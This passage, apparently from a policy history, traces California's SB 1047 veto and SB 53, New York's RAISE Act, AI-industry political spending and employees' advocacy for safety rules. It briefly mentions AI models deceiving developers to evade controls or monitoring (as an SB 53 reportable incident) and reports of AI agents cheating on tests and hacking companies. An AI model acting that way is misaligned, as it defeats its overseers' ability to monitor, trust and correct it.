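Anthropic's response to the veto was closer to the signers' statement. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, co-founder Jack Clark called the bill "a promising first step". He said that a large and thriving AI industry first needs mandatory safety policies and some way of checking that developers follow them. His post was warmer than the company's August letter, but it came too late to affect the outcome. Clark also welcomed Newsom's promise to keep working on the subject.

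### The campaigns for and against a signature

The employees were a small part of the effort to influence Newsom. Opposition to the bill came "from many quarters" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), so the companies did not have to oppose it alone.

On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and created liability "regardless of culpability". Those descriptions fitted the earlier drafts better than the final text. The Chamber's complaint about identity checks on cloud customers was better founded, because the August amendments had left those checks in the bill.

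Eight groups, including NetChoice, the Bay Area Council and the free-market R Street Institute, signed another letter supporting a veto. According to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, they argued that some of the bill's requirements went beyond the European Union's AI Act. They also complained that legislators had reduced a planned public computing cluster for researchers to a feasibility study, removing one of the bill's benefits for small developers.

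The Chamber of Progress, which represents Google and Meta, called the bill "a disastrous step backwards" in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, said the bill would burden open-source developers and make startups more dependent on proprietary systems. Opponents also circulated an *Open Letter* asking for a veto, and people could sign it through an online form.

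The political pressure came largely from Newsom's own party. In mid-August, Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it. Both represented the city that had elected the bill's author, so Newsom could veto it without appearing to side with Republicans or with the companies alone.

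Newsom also heard from wealthy investors. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which cited anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, the venture capitalist Ron Conway had apparently lobbied for a veto. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. The sources had just lost a political fight and had an interest in blaming donors. Their account makes it plausible that Conway had Newsom's attention, but it does not establish whether Newsom changed his mind or why.

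The sponsors reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 petition signatures supporting the bill. Several unions and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, also backed it. The law professor Lawrence Lessig and other academics called the bill a "solid step forward".

Poll results on the bill depended on the wording of the question. The Chamber of Commerce told respondents in its poll that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28% in favor and 46% against. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, then worked with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, to write a more neutral question. Mowshowitz reported that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The second poll is the better guide to public opinion, although few voters had thought much about the subject. A governor could reasonably expect few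 of them to remember a veto.

On 17 September, eight days after the employees' statement, Newsom said publicly that he was worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry. After he spoke, the odds that he would sign the bill fell that day from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but in his veto message he rejected the company's main argument and accepted part of the supporters' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in addressing the national security risks of AI. He added that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not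 act.

His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. The employees had written only about the most powerful models. Danger from small models would not make large ones safer, so the objection, taken at face value, was a reason to add rules for small models.

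Few people on either side took Newsom's veto message at face value. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had been worrying about a chilling effect two weeks earlier, and that a bill covering more companies would have made that effect worse. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had criticized the bill for leaving small models out. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

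The objection still has some merit. Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quoted, called it prescient because developers were learning to distill the abilities of large models into small ones. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very capable model and said its final training run had cost less than $6 million. SB 1047 would not have covered that model unless the legislature had lowered the cost threshold.

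Newsom's second objection was that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating AI by how it is used makes sense for software that reads medical scans or screens job applicants, but it does not address the risks the employees had named, since someone using a chatbot to plan a biological attack will not register it as a high-risk use. Astral Codex Ten made the same point by asking whether al-Qaeda would comply with California's regulations.

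The objection was also somewhat inaccurate. The bill's safety duties concerned only catastrophic harm, and the bill set no standards for drafting emails or answering customers. A company did have to test a large model even if it planned only harmless uses, but the test was about what other people could do with the model.

Newsom came closest to addressing the employees' claims when he wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He cited work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in state agencies. The employees had told him that companies could already test for severe harms. If they were right, the science was mature enough for the bill's central requirement, at least in a basic form. Newsom did not say they were wrong, or explain what evidence would have satisfied him. Wiener called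 the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said leading AI experts had helped to write it.

The statement's brevity did some harm, because the governor said he wanted data and the signers offered only their professional judgment. A longer document explaining which tests the companies already ran, and how reliable those tests were, would have been harder to ignore. It would probably also have attracted fewer signatures, and current employees might have needed their employers' permission to publish it.

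Newsom mentioned innovation only briefly, noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and warning against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The employees had not said whether the bill would slow the industry down, so he had no claim of theirs to answer on this point. Mowshowitz argued that investors saw little threat in the bill, because the share prices of Nvidia and the large technology companies barely moved after the veto. That is weak evidence, since many investors may have expected the veto or thought the bill's effects too distant to matter.

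Newsom's veto message did not mention the employees or the whistleblower protections, whereas the Assembly committee's June analysis had opened with *A Right to Warn*. But he also left out much of what the bill's opponents had raised, including open-source software, the shutdown requirement and the risk of lawsuits. Because he answered hardly anyone's arguments directly, his silence about the employees is poor evidence that he dismissed them in particular.

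Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while legislators could still amend the bill. An override was unlikely because it would have needed 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where fewer than 50 members had voted for the bill.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, would help the state develop "responsible guardrails" for AI. Li had worked at Google, a frontier developer, and had opposed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom then convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, before Wiener introduced a narrower bill the next year.

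## SB 53 in 2025: a narrower California law and less visible staff support

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out most of what companies fought in 2024. Current employees were much less visible in this campaign. The best-known statement by one of them came after Newsom signed the bill and was about how OpenAI had treated its supporters.

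### From the veto to a new bill

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37–0. Wiener added publication and reporting requirements in July, after the working group that Newsom set up following his veto of SB 1047 released its final report.

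The group, led by the three experts Newsom had named on the day of the veto, did not endorse any bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded directly to Newsom's demand for empirical evidence, arguing that evidence includes modeling, adversarial testing and historical comparison, as well as harm that has already happened. As an example, they noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. They also described how tobacco and oil companies had hidden what their own researchers knew, and concluded that AI developers should disclose more and let outsiders check what they disclose.

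The group found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and took much of that evidence from the companies' own publications. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By mid-2025, employers were publishing warnings similar to those of the employees who had asked Newsom in 2024 to trust their judgment that severe risks might come soon.

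The report draws most clearly on insiders in its pages on whistleblowers, where Bommasani and colleagues cited *A Right to Warn*. Like the signers, they worried about the limits of whistleblower law, since a developer could release a model that violated its own safety policy without breaking the law. They suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of a wider range of risks. However, they deliberately did not address non-disclosure agreements, one of the signers' main complaints.

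The 24 reviewers of the draft included Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, and Helen Toner, who had sat on its board. Ion Stoica, who had opposed SB 1047, and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported it, were also reviewers. The published report does not show what any of them changed.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use, and how they protect model weights and manage models used only inside the company. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments.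 Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as a model's intended uses.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
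| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | None |

The main change was from liability to disclosure. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a developer's precautions were inadequate, whereas SB 53 lets the developer choose its own. The state can fine the developer for failing to publish or follow those precautions, misleading the public about them, or not reporting an incident. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Wiener's office stressed in *What They Are Saying* that the bill created no "new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

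SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it allows fines when a company breaks a promise, whereas the final version of SB 1047 allowed them only after actual harm or an imminent threat. But the fines are small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section also does not cover smaller frontier developers.

Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

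The bill had been stronger in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described a version to which the committee was adding annual outside audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of models they used internally. By September, legislators had removed the audits, raised the threshold, made those assessments confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which the committee said was to address opponents' concerns. Removing the audits departed from the position of the working group, which had wanted independent checks on what companies disclosed.

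### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. In a letter that the committee reprinted, the company said it would still prefer federal rules, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It favored disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs.

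Endorsing the bill required little change from Anthropic, which by its own account already did most of what the bill required. It had also won changes that it failed to get in 2024, including 15 days to report an incident and no identity checks on cloud customers. A company that already pays for safety testing also benefits when a law makes its competitors do the same.

OpenAI was not on the committee's September list of supporters and opponents, but Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that the company wrote to Newsom's office while the bill was under negotiation. OpenAI wanted California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice.

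OpenAI's Jason Kwon later said "We did not oppose SB53" and that the company had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards. His posts appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter highly critical of the company. Kwon added that OpenAI was among the first to sign the European code and among the few developers testing models with the US and UK government institutes. If so, OpenAI already met the conditions it was proposing and could probably have satisfied California's law without doing anything new.

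OpenAI had not formally opposed SB 53, but the change it wanted would have removed much of the bill's effect on the company. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and Wiener's office pointed out that developers make their European disclosures privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires public ones.

The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A company that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks state law. The European code does not qualify as a substitute, and companies must still publish their frameworks.

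Google and Meta were also missing from the committee's list, but trade groups that represent them were on it. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce, and the trade group TechNet took a joint "oppose unless amended" position. They wrote that a revenue threshold would miss dangerous models from small companies, and cited DeepSeek. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The three groups also wanted 60 days to correct violations before any fine, and called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

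### Why staff were less visible

The committee's list names more than 50 supporting organizations, none of them a group of current staff at a frontier developer. Wiener's office quoted eight supporters in its September release and identified none of them as a frontier developer's employee. The bill's backers would have had good reason to include a staff letter like the one from September 2024 in either place, though employees may have contacted legislators privately. Former insiders were still involved in the debate, as the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, was a registered supporter.

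One likely reason is that current employees had less to dissent from. Anthropic supported the bill, and the other three companies had not publicly registered opposition. An OpenAI researcher who signed a letter for SB 53 would not strictly have been dissenting, because Kwon denied that the company opposed the bill.

The bill also needed less help. Two Assembly committees had approved it with no votes against, and it drew on recommendations from Newsom's own experts, which made another veto less likely. Employees who wanted strict rules may have been unwilling to put their credibility behind a bill without audits or liability. Employees also had little time to organize, because the legislature passed the final text on 13 September, eight days after the major amendments.

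Fear of their employer may also have kept some staff quiet, at least at OpenAI, where events that October showed that a senior employee considered public criticism risky. But Kwon said that staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation, and he shared a post from the SB 1047 debate in which OpenAI had told them so. Fifteen OpenAI employees had signed in 2024. Fear of OpenAI would also not explain the silence at Google and Meta, so the companies' milder positions and the bill's better prospects probably mattered more.

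### The Encode subpoena and Joshua Achiam

Encode, one of SB 53's three sponsors, had three full-time employees, including its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047. In August 2025, while the legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI, which also subpoenaed Encode. The San Francisco Standard reported this in September, but Calvin waited until after Newsom had signed the bill to give his full account, on 10 October. He told Goldman he had not wanted the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

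The subpoena was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Several of the requests were about whether Musk had funded or directed Encode. The seventh was for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said this covered his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He refused to hand them over, and said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it.

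Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine and that Encode's support for Musk and its incompletely disclosed funding raised fair questions about whether a competitor was behind the group. He said "all documents" is standard opening language, which lawyers then negotiate down, and that deputies often serve papers as a part-time job. OpenAI's law firm had told him the process server phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

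These points make the deputy's visit look less sinister and justify asking about Musk, but they do not explain why OpenAI needed every message about a state bill, including messages unrelated to him. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had no part in the lawsuit. Johnston said the subpoena in effect demanded a list of everyone the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including former employees. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* cited an NBC News report that seven nonprofits in all had received subpoenas. Calvin believed that OpenAI meant to intimidate people, and none of this proves that it did. But former employees who had talked privately to these groups now had reason to worry that OpenAI might read their messages.

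Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's posts the same day. Writing in a personal capacity, he said the company's conduct "doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly "a risk to my whole career". Achiam agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

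Achiam criticized OpenAI's conduct without saying whether he supported SB 53, and he disclosed nothing that Calvin had not already made public, so he was neither a dissenting signer nor a whistleblower. His post is still good evidence of the pressure on current staff, because he held a senior job and apparently thought that even this mild remark could damage his career. He remained at OpenAI, which dissolved the mission alignment team in February 2026 and made him chief futurist.

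Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics. That is plausible, since a company's researchers seldom see what its litigators do, and it would be another reason so few spoke up.

### Whom the whistleblower section protects

SB 53's special protections apply to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates "a specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the developer has broken no law.

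The employee may report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix it. Journalists are not on the list. A frontier developer may not punish such a report or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must show the reports to their directors and officers, except those accused in a report.

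An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting can sue. If they show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

The July version covered employees generally and gave some protection to outside firms that assess catastrophic risks and to their staff. It also required only a belief that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk, without also requiring a specific and substantial danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower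 Protections* warned that the limits could discourage employees with reasonable concerns.

How many people the amendments left out depends on what "responsible for" means. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, suggested that the phrase might cover anyone who works on information security, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thought that most employees whose work relates to AI safety were probably covered, but that a court might have to decide. The amendments more clearly left out contractors, whom frontier developers often hire to test models for dangerous abilities.

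LawAI also criticized the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Employees can rarely calculate how many people a possible disaster would kill or injure, and other states, such as New York, protect warnings about serious harm to one person. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, though a successful lawsuit could cost it much more.

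In its September release, Wiener's office overstated the final bill's reach, promising protection for "employees who reveal evidence of critical risk" without mentioning that only some employees would qualify. The best answer to the critics is that SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation to the government. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework, so an engineer outside the safety team can report that too. This closes much of the gap that *A Right to Warn* had criticized.

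SB 53 would probably not have helped with the early GPT-4 deployment in India, because that model seems to have been too small for the law to cover, as it was for SB 1047.

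## New York's RAISE Act and employees' donations to its sponsor, 2025 and 2026

In New York, employees of frontier developers supported an AI safety bill mainly by giving money to the politician who wrote it. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on condition that legislators rewrite much of it. By then its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, was running for Congress, and a super PAC that OpenAI's president had helped fund was running ads against him. About 16 OpenAI employees donated to his campaign. He narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

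### What the law required before and after Hochul's changes

When Bores introduced the bill, he wrote that AI developers should have a safety plan, let an outsider review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. Legislators dropped the outside review and the whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores said New York's labor law already provided most, if not all, of the whistleblower protections.

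The version that passed still went further than SB 53 by barring developers from releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill in return for a second bill that changes it. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Hochul objected in her signing memo that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows SB 53 but keeps some of New York's own provisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

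| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Small models trained to imitate large ones | Covered | Not covered |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must report its risk assessment |
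| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general suing violators |

Bores appears to have won on the deadline, which is 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, but lost ground on what developers must report. Most of the incidents in the final version involve actual death or injury, whereas the June text required a report once a developer had evidence of increased risk. The new office may matter more in the long run, because it can write further rules and will charge the companies fees to fund its work.

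### Where the companies stood

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it and also called for a federal law, TechCrunch reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. By then, the agreed text closely resembled a California law that both companies already had to follow, so their statements are weak evidence of what either company thought of the June version.

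Google and Meta seem to have taken no public position on the bill, but their trade groups did. CCIA (2025), a computer industry association they both belong to, asked Hochul to veto it and argued that it would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their tools. The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, said the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in New York.

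Bores told Transformer, for its article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some had engaged with them in detail. He was angrier with venture capital investors, who he said had offered no real edits and then spent heavily to kill the bill. A lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year.

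AI company employees do not seem to have written a letter supporting the RAISE Act like the one for SB 1047. Transformer listed labor groups, startups, investors and AI experts among the bill's supporters, but no group of employees at frontier AI developers. The best-known insider it named was Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google.

### Leading the Future, its funders and OpenAI

Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would back candidates from both parties who were friendly to the AI industry. Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and says it wants a national framework. In 2025 the group and its nonprofit affiliate, Build American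 AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws.

Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave a combined $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Ron Conway, the investor who had reportedly lobbied Newsom to veto SB 1047, also donated.

OpenAI was not on the list. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations.

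OpenAI was not entirely separate from Leading the Future, because Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also includes a text message in which the director of Build American AI named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this. Nothing public shows a payment from OpenAI, although Build American AI does not have to name its donors. The evidence supports saying that OpenAI's president funded the campaign against Bores, but not that the company did.

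The campaign began before the RAISE Act was law. In December 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with it, Leading the Future launched an ad saying the bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules". An anonymous source who had seen Hochul's edits told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul, so she had financial reasons to listen to both sides.

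Leading the Future had spent about $8.2 million against the RAISE Act's sponsor by primary day, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026).

### The money behind Bores

Groups that favor AI safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent opposing him. Much of that money came from people connected to Anthropic. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption, and its total donations had reached at least $40 million by October 2026. A spokesman for Public First Action said the $20 million was only for educating the public about AI policy, so it is unclear how much of Anthropic's corporate money helped Bores.

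Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the related Public First super PAC in May, and five of his employees gave it a total of $2.2 million, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Public First then helped fund a committee that spent $13 million on Bores. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC supporting Bores. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million.

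Leading the Future said all this showed that Bores was the candidate an AI company had bought. The accusation was self-serving but had some basis because, as with SB 53, Anthropic's employees and investors stood to gain from rules that imposed the same costs on competitors. The researcher Molly White told Michigan Public, in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that the political fight mirrored the commercial one between OpenAI and Anthropic. Meanwhile, Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California, and it joined Google in backing another for California's legislative races.

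### How many employees gave to Bores

Federal campaigns report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and two news organizations added up the donations to Bores by donors' employer. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* counts contributions, apparently up to the end of March 2026. Mission Local counted donors and used filings up to June, but published totals for only two companies.

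| Employer in the filings | Transformer, to about March 2026 | Mission Local, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $186,000 in 56 contributions | $254,000 from 45 people |
| Google | $73,800 in 30 contributions | No figure |
| OpenAI | $57,500 in 21 contributions | $86,000 from 16 people |
| Meta | $16,250 in 7 contributions | No figure |

The number of Google and Meta donors is uncertain because one person can make several contributions. Since nobody could give Bores more than $7,000, the Google money must have come from 11 to 30 people and the Meta money from three to seven.

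These figures are approximate because campaigns need not name donors who give them $200 or less in total, and filings sometimes list the wrong employer. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found a donor listed under OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024. The tracker's OpenAI page also includes Cullen O'Keefe, whom the sponsors of SB 1047 were already describing as a former employee in September 2024.

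In Transformer's records, 16 people at OpenAI gave to Bores, while only Brockman gave to Leading the Future. About as many then-current employees, 15, had signed the SB 1047 statement, although OpenAI grew a great deal in between.

Hardly any of these donors disagreed with their employer's position. Anthropic's staff and chief executive were on the same side. OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act, and Google and Meta had no stated position on it. The OpenAI donors were opposing political spending by the company's president, which OpenAI said was not company spending.

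### A donation compared with a signature

Employees can sign a letter anonymously, but they cannot make a large donation that way. Campaigns must report the donor's name, address and employer, and in the last weeks before an election they must report gifts of $1,000 or more on the Federal Election Commission's *FEC Form 6* (2026). Open letters are meant to be widely read, but few people read these filings, so a donor's manager may never find out.

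A donation also helps even if nobody notices it. A donor can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and general election, though the campaign can spend only the primary half before the primary. The candidate decides how to use the donation, unlike super PAC money. Seven thousand dollars is a lot of money for most people, but less so for AI researchers, who often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year.

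A few employees gave far more through super PACs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and another $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that tech workers and unions launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000 to Public First.

A donation to Bores is imperfect evidence of support for the RAISE Act, mainly because it supports a candidate rather than the bill. Bores had left the data company Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement, and he had positions on other issues that Congress votes on. A donor might have supported him for any of these reasons, or despite disliking parts of the RAISE Act.

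The donors seem to have given mainly because of AI. Six of the eight OpenAI donors to Bores on Transformer's list also gave to Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress in California. The most obvious connection between the two candidates was that each had written his state's AI safety law.

### Staff criticism and Brockman's second $25 million

Some OpenAI employees also objected openly. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Lehane to explain the company's relationship with Leading the Future. OpenAI published its statement soon afterwards, on 1 June. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who had donated the maximum to Bores, welcomed it and added, "personally I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF". Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show congressional aides a post in which OpenAI distanced itself from the group.

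Cerón Uribe was blunter in a July statement to WIRED, naming Brockman among the "tech billionaires" who had funded Leading the Future "to keep AI unregulated". He said he worried that his four years of research on AI's harms would go to waste without rules to hold companies accountable. Seven current OpenAI employees, including Cerón Uribe and Wolfe, gave Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000 in all. Leading the Future had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June.

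Cerón Uribe's description of the group's aims was somewhat out of date. Leading the Future had by then endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions trying to defeat its sponsor. After employees complained, OpenAI had also withdrawn its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and had endorsed a stricter one.

Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give another $25 million in early 2026. In June he told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credited the staff, and Brockman's own words at least partly support that. But the money was already overdue when employees confronted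 Lehane in May, so Brockman may have had doubts before then. If staff pressure did stop the payment, it kept $25 million from the group, far more than OpenAI employees gave to Bores and Guardrails Alliance combined.

### The primary and what came after

Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Fortune (2026) reported that he then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters preferred regulating AI or leaving it alone.

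Neither side got the result it paid for. Leading the Future's ads may have helped keep Bores out of Congress in a close race, but the winner also wanted to regulate AI. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the industry-funded Chamber of Progress, pointed out that Public First Action had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and could not.

Bores had warned that the attacks would scare other legislators away from AI bills, and they may still deter those without wealthy supporters. The attacks on him drew donors who gave more than the attackers spent, but their donations also let opponents say he depended on billionaires. In November, the candidate AI super PACs spent the most on in the general election lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they supported (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Legislators elsewhere may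 conclude that the industry's spending is easier to withstand than it seemed in 2025.

Bores remained in the Assembly for the time being and kept working with the sponsors of other state laws. On 3 September 2026 he, Wiener, the New York senator Andrew Gounardes and two Illinois legislators published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. They asked all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, citing reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and outsiders could verify that they were following it.

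The request was unusual because the five legislators had spent years writing binding rules. Bores had said he wrote the RAISE Act because companies had not kept the voluntary promises they made to the White House in 2023. The legislators said that AI was now likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that they did not see an agreement between companies as a replacement for laws.

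## The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026, which some employers endorsed

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI progress, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had about ten times as many signers as the 2024 statement on SB 1047, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. They also supported no bill, so they were not dissenting from an employer's position on one.

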